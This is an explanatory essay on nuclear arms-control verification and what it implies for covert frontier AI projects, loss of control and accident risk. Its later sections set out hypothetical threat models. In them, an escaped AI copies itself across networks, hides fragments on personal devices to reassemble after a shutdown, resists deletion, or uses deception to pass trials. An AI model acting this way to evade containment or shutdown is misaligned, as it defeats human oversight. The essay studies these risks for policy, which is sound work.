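# Covert AI projects, accident risk and the limits of nuclear-style tolerance of treaty violations

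## What did nuclear arms control tolerate, and why?

From 1972 onwards, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, signed a series of treaties that limited their nuclear forces. Neither side could be sure of detecting every violation, but American governments signed anyway because they reasoned that a few hidden missiles would not let Moscow attack and escape retaliation. Proposals for international limits on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raise a similar question about how much secret cheating the parties could tolerate. AI may differ in an important way, because a secret project might cause a catastrophe by accident if its developers lost control of the system, and a rival's ability to retaliate would not prevent that. Whether the nuclear tolerance of small violations could apply to AI depends on what the nuclear powers tolerated and why.

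### What verification can and cannot find

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress, divides this work into stages. Negotiators define in the treaty what counts as a breach. Each side then collects data, which its analysts use to build a picture of the other side's forces. Political leaders decide whether that picture shows compliance and, if not, how to respond. Most of the data comes from each country's own satellites, radars and listening stations, which diplomats call national technical means. Since the 1980s, treaties have added data exchanges and inspections on the other side's soil.

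No combination of these methods gives certainty. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to certify with complete confidence that no undiscovered illegal nuclear weapon exists anywhere in the world. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. When the Senate examined the treaty, Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser to President Reagan, testified that it could not guarantee against a few missiles hidden in the Soviet Union, according to the press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* explains that only inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, would have offered hope of such a guarantee, and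 that the negotiators stopped short of them because Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right in the United States.

So the officials who defended these treaties knew that some cheating could go undetected, and they needed a rule for how much of it they could tolerate.

### The standard of adequate verification

The rule came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the first limits on long-range nuclear forces in 1972 and a second treaty, SALT II, in 1979. According to Krass's history *Verification* (1985), President Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the American delegation. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty met this test if US intelligence would detect, in time for an effective US response, any Soviet cheating that posed "a significant military risk" or upset the strategic balance.

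Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, gave the idea its best-known form when he told the Senate, in defense of SALT II, that a Soviet cheater would face a "double bind." Cheating small enough to stay hidden would be too small to matter militarily, and so hardly worth the political risk, while cheating large enough to matter would be discovered in time to respond. One senator objected to the word "adequately" as a standard for verification, but Krass points out that without a working definition of adequacy there would be no arms control at all.

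The Reagan administration demanded "effective" rather than "adequate" verification, a change that Krass considered little more than symbolic. Nitze's definition at the INF hearings supports Krass's view, because it is close to the old test: if the other side went beyond the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States would detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit" (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). The more substantive change came in 1992, when Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that monitoring should also detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. Even then, nobody in charge of the policy promised to detect every violation.

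In arms control, a militarily significant violation is one large enough to change the military balance in a way that matters. Much of the confidence that such violations would be detected came from the nature of the weapons. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman, two academics writing in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), observed that a new Soviet missile would have to go through development, testing, production and deployment, and that American sensors could watch for each stage. If the United States had only an even chance of noticing each one, they wrote, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. Their calculation treats the four chances as independent, which overstates the likelihood of detection, because a programme in a place where nobody was looking could go unnoticed at several stages for the same reason.

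Hiding INF missiles would have posed a related problem for a cheater. The CIA statement conceded that Moscow might hide some, but said it could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being detected. Nitze expected a hidden force to become less reliable every year, until its own commanders doubted that it would work.

### Why a few hidden missiles changed so little

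The double bind works only if small violations are harmless, and the theory of deterrence gives the reason to think they are. A second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. Missile submarines are the standard example, because they are hard to find. A state with such a force discourages attack by threatening severe retaliation, which is called deterrence by punishment. Gerard Smith, who led the American side at the first SALT talks, held that the main purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter their use. Krass applied this reasoning to treaties, writing that a state that can always retaliate "can tolerate even rather substantial shifts in the strategic balance".

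Hidden missiles are useful to a rival only if its leaders can fire them or credibly threaten to. Before firing, those leaders have to judge whether the attack would destroy enough of the victim's arsenal to make retaliation bearable. If it would not, they have the same reason to hold back as they did without the hidden missiles. A violation becomes dangerous when it would reduce the victim's surviving force below the level needed to deter an attack. Monitoring therefore has to detect a programme heading for that point early enough for the victim to respond, but it does not need to catch much smaller violations.

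Suppose, for illustration, that a country expects 200 of its warheads to survive an all-out attack. Its rival secretly builds 50 extra warheads, which could destroy 20 of those survivors and leave 180. The prospect of 180 warheads in reply would deter a leader from attacking as well as 200 would. Suppose also that retaliation would stop deterring only if the country had fewer than 100 surviving warheads. At the same rate of loss, the rival would need 250 hidden warheads to bring the country down to that threshold, which would take five years at 50 a year. If monitoring exposes the programme at the end of the third year, the country can still count on 140 survivors and has two years to send more submarines to sea or build more missiles.

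The argument for tolerating violations depends on having many weapons that would survive an attack, as both superpowers did. By the same arithmetic, a country with only 25 surviving weapons could not tolerate the loss of 20.

US officials have made this calculation with real forces. Hafemeister notes that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in its 1992 report on START, a treaty that cut long-range weapons, drew on a model of a nuclear exchange to estimate surviving forces with and without violations. The Obama administration used the same reasoning to defend New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the State Department judged Russian cheating would have little if any effect on American second-strike forces. Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote in a letter, which Fox News (2015) described, that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant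 cheating" even if it tried. If Russia did exceed the limits, he added, the Pentagon could put submarines and bombers on higher alert and load them with extra warheads. A 2012 Pentagon study, quoted in the Ploughshares Fund's *Modernization and Strategic Stability with Russia* (2012), found that no plausible Russian expansion would bring a militarily significant advantage, mainly because so much of the American force would survive.

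On this reasoning, a government could accept an uncomfortably large violation. Krass discusses a 1980s proposal to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The ban would have been considered adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of noticing secret production equal to 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. A cheater could then have made 1 per cent a year, or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or a tonne of plutonium, without reliable detection. Krass estimated that this was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. It might not have upset the strategic balance, because existing arsenals were so large and the cheater would still have had to build and deploy the weapons in secret. But a government could have found this standard hard to defend in public. Brown warned that a president who called it adequate would quite likely end up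 on the front page of the *New York Times*.

### Two senses of tolerance

Brown and Nitze defended signing an agreement even though some violations would go undetected. A government can also tolerate a violation by detecting it and not responding. People often confuse these two kinds of tolerance, but the reasons for them differ. Signing despite imperfect monitoring is reasonable if any undetected violations will be too small to matter. A government that lets a known violation pass is judging that a strong response would do more harm than good, perhaps by wrecking an otherwise useful treaty, and it can misjudge this even with perfect monitoring.

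The INF Treaty provides an example of each. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23s, Soviet missiles of a type that the treaty required Moscow to destroy. Until then, according to the presidential report that Hafemeister reproduces, Washington had not known that any of these missiles were in Eastern Europe. Three countries turned out to have 72 between them. The US government concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty's rules on elimination. The 72 missiles, which American monitoring had missed, were more than a clerical error but a tolerable number compared with the 1,846 that the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty.

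The other INF case began after inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States became aware of a Russian violation after 2010, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), and stayed in the treaty until August 2019. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced diplomatic, military and economic measures in response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). One speaker at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives still favored remaining, arguing that it was easier to expose, counter and reverse Russian violations from inside the treaty.

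Under the treaties of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union first took suspected breaches to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in private. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told senators that confidentiality had led to candid exchanges and helped solve problems (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979). Ifft, looking back over several decades of such efforts, wrote that responding effectively to violations was probably the weakest part of verification.

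### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The best-documented violation of the Cold War treaties was a radar under construction in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles so that each superpower would stay vulnerable to the other's retaliation. Because a nationwide defence would have needed large radars to track incoming warheads, the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, where they would be of little use for guiding interceptors. Such radars were also easy to monitor, since they took about five to seven years to build and could not be hidden from satellites.

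In July 1983 US intelligence found such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes a transmitter building about 180 feet tall and 500 feet long, and a receiver building 90 feet taller. Analysts thought that work had begun in 1981 or 1982. The United States had thus missed the site for a year or more despite its size, most likely because it had no reason to search that region. The system still met the test of adequate verification, because the discovery came years before the radar could have operated.

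Getting rid of the radar took much longer. Soviet delegates told the commission that it was for tracking objects in space, an explanation that even critics of Reagan's policy found unconvincing. American officials repeatedly demanded complete dismantlement, both in the commission and at summits, but did little to back the demand with penalties. In May 1986 Reagan stopped observing the limits of the unratified SALT II treaty in response to Soviet violations in general, but no military measure targeted the radar itself. In March 1987 the White House declared compliance with past agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, yet it signed the INF Treaty nine months later.

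Mikhail Gorbachev tried several ways to settle the dispute, including a proposal to turn the site into an international centre for peaceful space research. In September 1989 he agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister admitted to the Supreme Soviet that the radar was a "clear violation". By February 1993 demolition crews had cut the receiver building from 19 storeys to five, and the Russians had asked to turn the remains into a furniture factory.

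The radar seems to have been a clear violation without military significance, although the full intelligence record is not public. Hafemeister, who worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee at the end of the Cold War, reached the same conclusion. The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar's main job was detecting and tracking missiles, and that it closed the last gap in the Soviet early-warning network. Former Soviet officials have since said that the site was chosen because a lawful location at Norilsk, in the far north, stood on permafrost and would have cost too much. Defense Department officials, however, thought the site ideal for directing a missile defence, and the White House wrote in 1985 that such a defence could erode the American deterrent.

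### The case against tolerance

Critics at the time argued that Soviet violations went largely unpunished. In *The Verification Issue*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) argued that the violations had often been militarily significant, citing the radar and a new mobile missile, the SS-25. In his view, Moscow had faced almost no political or military consequences, and events had disproved the SALT-era belief that the mere possibility of detection would deter cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* likewise argues that since 1961 the Soviets had kept what they gained from violations because Washington never imposed an offsetting loss.

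Others cared less about the size of a violation than about what it revealed. Krass describes a "legalistic" school that sees every breach as a test of good faith and of the other side's resolve. The Reagan White House took this view in 1985, warning that small violations could become "precedents for future, more threatening violations" if nobody responded to them.

The Krasnoyarsk case supports this argument. According to Russian accounts that Koch and colleagues cite, the Soviet leadership knew that the site broke the treaty and expected the Americans to find the radar quickly, but went ahead because it expected them to treat the matter as a technicality. The expectation of detection did not deter Moscow because it was counting on tolerance in the second sense. Koch and colleagues studied three other cases, from Weimar Germany to North Korea, and found that fear of exposure had at most a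 partial effect in each. They concede that their sample includes only cheaters, which is bound to make deterrence look less effective.

A stricter standard that requires monitors to catch every violation will also produce more false alarms, as Krass warned. In 1987, for example, American agencies split three to three on whether Soviet underground tests had exceeded the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. President Reagan sided with the agencies that thought they had, and accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation. Measurements at the Soviet test site in 1988, together with a proper allowance for the local geology, discredited the charge, and the United States withdrew it in 1990. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on the question in 1987, believed that the process had been politicised.

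The dispute about cheating rested on a dispute about what nuclear weapons are for. Nitze, who opposed SALT II in 1979, told the Senate that if nothing beyond a minimum deterrent counts as significant, then none of the treaty's limits were strategically significant either. Taken far enough, the argument that cheating is harmless while a country can still retaliate implies that the treaty is unimportant too. People who thought only survivable forces counted therefore had to value a treaty for its predictability or for lowering tension. Others thought a lead in warheads could intimidate an opponent in a crisis, even one able to retaliate, so they had a consistent reason to worry about modest violations.

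Judging by these cases, the critics were right that responses were slow and mostly verbal. Their claim that the violations endangered the United States was weaker. The six years between the discovery of the radar and the promise to dismantle it embarrassed Washington, but American submarines could still retaliate throughout, which gave diplomacy time to work.

### The terms of the AI problem

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Developers train these systems by using large numbers of specialised chips to adjust a model's internal settings over weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It roughly indicates how capable a model will be, and it depends on physical chips and electricity, so designers of possible AI agreements often propose limiting it, much as SALT's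 negotiators counted missile launchers. A covert project is AI development that breaks an agreement and that its sponsors hide from the other parties.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It need not end in disaster, because the developers may notice and retrain the system or shut it down. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their interests. No treaty yet limits frontier AI. A government may be running a secret programme today, but it would not be violating such a treaty, so covert projects in the strict sense remain hypothetical.

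## Why might the same tolerance fail for an AI accident?

Harold Brown's double bind rests on the assumption that hidden cheating could hurt the other side only by strengthening the cheater's position in a war or crisis. A secret AI project could do enormous harm without strengthening anyone. If its developers lost control of their system, the catastrophe might strike their own country as well as its rivals, and no number of missile submarines at sea would protect those rivals.

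### The argument step by step

No single author has set out the whole case, but different writers have defended its parts. They fit together as four premises:

1. A threat of retaliation prevents only harm that someone chooses to do and could be frightened out of choosing.
2. The people who run a covert project do not choose to lose control of their system.
3. The harm from a loss of control may reach every country.
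4. After a loss of control, no response may be enough to prevent that harm.

If all four hold, the harm a violation can do does not depend on the military balance. A covert project could cause a catastrophe even if it were too small to concern any defence ministry, so Brown's assurance that small cheating is harmless would not hold for AI.

In ordinary deterrence theory, threats work only on choices. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) applies this idea to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. It argues that threats can deter people who use such a system as a weapon, but not the system itself. Starting a covert project is a choice, so a threat might stop a government from doing it. Once the work is under way, though, the threat does not make the engineers' mistakes less likely.

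Almost by definition, nobody chooses to lose control of a misaligned AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence research. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty says it is in no one's interest to build superhuman machines that then go rogue. Leaders might knowingly risk this outcome, but they would not want it.

MIRI also makes the strongest version of the claim about global harm. Its full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), warns that any actor building a superintelligence "anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone". MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result of building one with present methods. That forecast is bleaker than many experts would give, but the premise does not depend on it. *Superintelligence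 Strategy* (2025), which expects states to hold one another back by threatening to sabotage AI projects, also treats one state's loss of control as a danger to all the others. A reader who thinks such an accident unlikely could still accept that a system able to copy itself over the internet would spread across borders. The premise is worded with "may" because a weaker system might do only local damage.

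The claim that no response may suffice is the most open to dispute. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive most disasters AI might cause, such as wars or engineered diseases, but regard a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence as irreversible. They therefore want to stop development before anyone has trained such a system. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, reaches a similar conclusion about timing but starts from a more cautious proposal, under which the United States and China would only declare their large training runs. Daley writes that monitors have "information, not a warning" if they detect a forbidden run only after its developers have trained and copied the model.

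The usual military response could make an accident more likely. The AI counterpart of Robert Gates's plan to load extra warheads onto submarines and bombers would be to restart one's own programme. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies this choice in an economic model of two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. In its illustrative numbers, the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy what both countries value is 10 per cent if both keep the pause, 20 per cent if one secretly advances, and 40 per cent if the other restarts in reply. A government that wants to recover its strategic position can still rationally choose to restart, even though doing so doubles the risk of catastrophe in this example.

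### Two harm curves

Plotting harm against the size of a violation shows the difference. In the nuclear case, the curve stays near zero until the violation is large. The imaginary country with 200 surviving warheads would be in no greater danger until its rival had hidden about 250, and it could raise that threshold by sending more submarines to sea. Nuclear planners never knew exactly how many surviving weapons would deter an enemy, but the superpowers had so many that they could deter each other even if their estimates were wrong.

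For an AI accident, the horizontal axis measures the capability of the secret system, or roughly the computing power behind it. The vertical axis gives the probability of catastrophe. The curve stays at zero until the system is capable enough that losing control of it could be catastrophic. At that danger threshold, the curve jumps to the probability that the developers lose control. The threshold does not depend on the other side's arsenal, so a government cannot move it by building submarines.

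Nobody knows where the threshold lies, so the estimated risk rises gradually with a project's size instead of jumping at one point. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 100 units of computing power, and a project beyond it has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A project of 19 units has a one-in-ten chance of being past the threshold, so it carries a risk of 2 per cent. The risk is 10 per cent at 55 units and 20 per cent at 100. On these numbers, only projects below 10 units are safe to overlook, however well armed other countries are. Scher and colleagues respond to this uncertainty by proposing a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a low limit that several models had already passed by 2025 without disaster.

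The two curves also call for different ways of measuring a violation. Nuclear planners could measure cheating as a share of existing weapons material. The proposed ban on fissile material that Krass described, for instance, defined tolerable cheating as a percentage of the American stockpile. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk from AI chips depends on the absolute number that are unmonitored. They therefore reject the argument that monitors need not hunt for old chips because newly made ones will soon far outnumber them. A hidden cluster large enough to train a dangerous system is just as dangerous if the rest of the world has a hundred times as many chips as if it has ten times as many.

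This limits how far the nuclear record applies to AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argued, with some optimism, that checking the use of AI chips would mostly pose the kinds of problems nuclear inspectors had already overcome, provided that governments prepared for it. That may well be right about how hard it is to detect violations, but it does not settle how many violations monitors can safely miss.

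### How the risk adds up

The risk of an accident grows with the number of projects. If each project has probability p of ending in catastrophe, independently of the others, then all n projects avoid catastrophe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If five covert projects each carry a 5 per cent risk of disaster, again purely for illustration, the chance that at least one ends in disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With fourteen projects, disaster becomes more likely than not. Hidden warheads are different because someone has to decide to use them. Five countries with 50 secret warheads each would have to agree to attack together to overwhelm the country with 200 surviving warheads, whereas any one of five AI projects could cause an accident on its own.

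The formula probably overstates the total risk, because real projects would share methods and therefore flaws. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the method all five projects use is unsafe. If it is, each project has a 25 per cent chance of disaster; otherwise there is no danger. Each project still carries a 5 per cent risk, but the chance of at least one disaster falls from 23 per cent to about 15. Developers can also learn from one another's near misses, though a covert project has every reason to hide its own.

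Risk also builds up over time. Gan's model separates the danger of training a stronger system from the danger of keeping an existing one in use, so a project that stops advancing still carries risk. A 1 per cent chance of an accident each month adds up to about 11 per cent over a year.

How much risk another project adds depends on what the others are doing. In Gan's main scenario, a country racing at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a second country racing behind it raises the global figure only to 80 per cent. The increase is small partly because the first figure is already high, and partly because Gan assumes that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from both, perhaps by intervening against its rival's programme. Under that assumption, a two-year pause by both countries cuts the risk to 7 per cent. Without it, the same pause leaves the risk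 at 79 per cent, because the country that is behind goes on to finish its own development, and Gan assumes it learns about safety half as fast. So one country's caution protects the world only if it can also stop the less careful projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, adds that every new actor able to do frontier work makes a coordinated pause harder to arrange.

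### Nuclear weapons could also cause accidents

The threat of retaliation did not prevent nuclear accidents either. In November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command displayed a training scenario as a real Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. Officers recognised in time that both alarms were false. A commander could also have launched without authority, or acted before new orders arrived. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this kind of failure with a phrase from the Cuban missile crisis: there is always "someone who doesn't get the word".

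The standard of adequate verification covered whether hidden missiles would give Moscow a military advantage, but not whether someone might fire them by mistake. A critic of the AI argument can therefore reply that the superpowers lived for decades with a risk of accidental catastrophe that the threat of retaliation could not prevent, and still signed treaties they could not fully verify. If that was reasonable, tolerating a small accident risk from covert AI might be reasonable too.

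One reason is that hidden missiles added little to a danger that already existed. Suppose two countries lawfully hold 10,000 warheads, with a 1 per cent annual risk of a catastrophic accident that grows in proportion to the number of warheads. Fifty hidden warheads would raise that risk to 1.005 per cent. By contrast, under an agreement that had halted dangerous AI development, a covert project might account for nearly all of the remaining risk. This argument is weaker if the agreement lets lawful projects continue close to the danger threshold, because they would carry accident risks of their own.

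People also still decide what happens after a nuclear false alarm, whereas after a loss of control, the AI system may decide. Officers can doubt the warning on their screens, and a president who learns that the other side has fired a single missile by mistake can choose not to fire back. Fear of retaliation gives them a strong reason to check first.

Surviving the Cold War does not prove that the risk was small either, since the two countries may have been lucky. But the critic is right that governments accept some risk of catastrophic accidents. Even if retaliation offers no protection, whether a violation is tolerable also depends on the size of the risk.

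The early nuclear programme is a closer parallel than the later false alarms. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Such an accident would have harmed every country, and no country could have responded to it with weapons. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, Arthur Compton, who helped lead the bomb project, put the acceptable chance at three in a million. A 5 per cent risk is more than 16,000 times as large.

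### Could governments contain an escaped system?

Losing control of an AI system may be reversible. If the system runs only in data centres, switching it off is technically fairly simple, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a plan for harder cases, based on what an AI system needs to keep operating on a large scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. The mildest measures would affect one data centre at most. More serious incidents would call for shutting down groups of data centres and cutting network connections. The last resort would be turning off power and other essential services over wide areas. Because this could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, Gruetzemacher reserves it for when humanity is about to lose control of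 its future.

Gruetzemacher accepts that regaining control would be impossible in some cases, but argues that better security could make it possible in many of them, though still with heavy losses. For example, power stations could have physical off-switches that only people can operate, and robots could require authorisation that software cannot forge. An escaped system with no robots or factories of its own would also need time to acquire them, and in a world that had given up advanced AI, satellites or inspectors might notice the construction.

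Secrecy makes containment harder, however. Authorities can switch off only the machines they can find and reach. Foreign governments might not know where a covert project was, or even that it existed, and its sponsor would have to admit a violation to ask for help. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was responsible emerged as a key need in deciding how to respond internationally. A hidden origin would delay that identification, and a slow response could cause containment to fail. Gruetzemacher describes a narrow window after a system has escaped but before it has spread.

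After that, governments might have to act everywhere at once. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three extreme measures: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools for fighting the rogue system. Gruetzemacher cites this work to support the claim that a complete network shutdown would be particularly difficult. Even a successful shutdown might not stop the system permanently, because it could hide pieces of itself on people's phones and computers, along with a program that monitored the news and reassembled the pieces once the emergency was over.

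Containment would still reduce the risk. If it worked 60 per cent of the time, a project's chance of causing a catastrophe would fall from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, and the chance that at least one of five independent projects caused one would fall from 23 per cent to about 10 per cent. But this improvement would come from control over infrastructure, so it would not restore the old link between harm and the military balance. A violation that forced governments to turn off a continent's electricity would also be a disaster even if containment worked.

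### Could governments deter or bargain with it?

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that threats are unlikely to deter an AI system that can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, because deterrence needs an adversary that perceives threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. Gruetzemacher is more hopeful. Heιthinks a system considering a takeover cannot be confident of success if infrastructure is robust and the plans for containment are credible. This is deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed.

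Gruetzemacher's argument seems sound for some systems, since a system that can plan a takeover can presumably estimate its chances. But knowing those chances would restrain only systems that stood to gain by waiting. Gruetzemacher concedes that a system that knows it will soon be replaced may take significant risks. The threat of nuclear retaliation would add little deterrence in either case, because a system spread across many countries has no cities of its own to lose.

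Governments could also try to bargain with the system, offering it computing power or a guarantee against deletion in return for restraint. For that to work, each side would need to trust the other's promises, and a system that kept growing more capable would have less reason to keep its own. In a covert project, the only people able to negotiate early on might be the developers who had just lost control and were hiding the fact.

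### The separate argument about power

Many people worry about covert projects because a government that secretly built a far more capable AI, and kept control of it, might be able to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this danger separately from a takeover by a misaligned system. They also point out that the two outcomes are in tension, because a government can use its AI to dominate others only while it controls the AI. Daley's concern is also about power. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting AI monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

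The risk that a covert project wins and the risk that it causes an accident can each support strict verification, but evidence against one may not weaken the case for the other. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has put a covert project's chance of "victory" at less than 10 per cent in one of its scenarios, because the project would have to stay hidden and advance fast enough. A project that stayed hidden but advanced too slowly to win could still cross the danger threshold.

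In one such case in Gan's model, the country that is behind cheats throughout a three-year pause while the leader waits. The cheating country catches up after a year, then spends two more years at levels where the model assigns it a risk of catastrophe. The leader still restarts on schedule and is first to build an AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If winning means building that AI first, the cheating achieves nothing and exposes both countries to two years of accident risk.

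A similar gap arises when governments choose how much monitoring to pay for. In Gan's example, a country gains 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from cheating and getting caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. Monitoring that good would deter a government that calculated correctly, but one that misjudged the odds and cheated anyway would still have about a 68 per cent chance of escaping detection until it was too late to respond.

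## How likely is a secret AI project to lose control of its system?

The examples so far used 5 and 20 per cent as illustrative values of p, the chance that a covert project causes a catastrophe once it has passed the danger threshold. As far as anyone knows, no project has passed it, so p cannot be calculated from past outcomes. Estimates have to rely on expert opinion, the behaviour of weaker systems and the history of other dangerous work done in secret.

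### What experts estimate

The usual source is a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which predates all of today's leading models. They questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and journals. In one version of the question, they asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

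The wording of the question affected the answers more than it should have. Grace and colleagues asked another group about the same outcome, but only where the cause was people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10 per cent. Loss of control is just one way AI could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. If the researchers surveyed had held firm estimates, the narrower question would probably not have produced the higher median.

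Estimates were lower in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates remained about as far apart as at the start.

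Newer estimates have not narrowed the range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 20 per cent from the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, 10 to 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.9 per cent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, among others. It warns that many of these people gave no time frame and that they do not all mean the same thing by "doom". The audience at a public event on AI and extinction at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a version of Grace's question. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the organisers had added a phrase to the question about AI development continuing unimpeded.

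*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 language models from 33 developers using Grace's question. The median answer was 10 per cent, nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, and almost all gave loss of control as the most likely cause. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk itself. The models were trained on much the same books and websites, so their answers are far from independent.

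The International AI Safety Report, written by more than a hundred experts and chaired by Bengio, gives no single figure for the likelihood of loss of control. The 2026 edition, published in February, described wide disagreement among experts and judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities that loss of control would require, though they were improving in some of them. That judgement is now ten months old and predates both incidents described below.

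These figures estimate the total danger from AI rather than p. That total depends on whether anyone builds a sufficiently capable system, how many projects do so, and the risk from war and misuse as well as accidents. Suppose someone gives the survey's median answer of 5 per cent and thinks there is an even chance that anybody ever passes the danger threshold. The risk if somebody does pass it is then 10 per cent. If a single project accounts for all of that risk, p is 10 per cent. If five independent projects share it, p is about 2 per cent for each, and if half of the total danger comes from misuse and war, p falls further, to about 1 per cent. The same survey answer is therefore consistent with values of p from about 1 to 10 per cent. Assuming the same even odds, the superforecasters' figure implies a p below 1 per cent, while Bengio's could imply one as high as 40 per cent.

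### The sceptics' case

Some researchers think such numbers should be given no weight. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the most developed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did and about as gradually, over decades, because organisations are slow to reorganise their work around a new tool. They see no reason to expect people to lose control of AI suddenly.

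Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on a distinction between capability and power. In their view, a system may be very good at planning or programming, but it can do serious harm only with the access that people give it, and companies do not give a system important work until it has performed reliably on less important work. They apply this to the thought experiment of an AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world to make more of them. They also argue that a system that misunderstood its instructions so badly would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. Deception might let a dangerous system pass such trials, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on.

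Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that safety depends on giving AI the right goals. Operators of other hazardous technology already use audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each component can access, and these methods can work even if a component is faulty. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero, though further research might settle this. Until then, they argued in a separate 2024 essay, governments should not base policy on estimates of that probability, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor an accepted theory from which to derive them.

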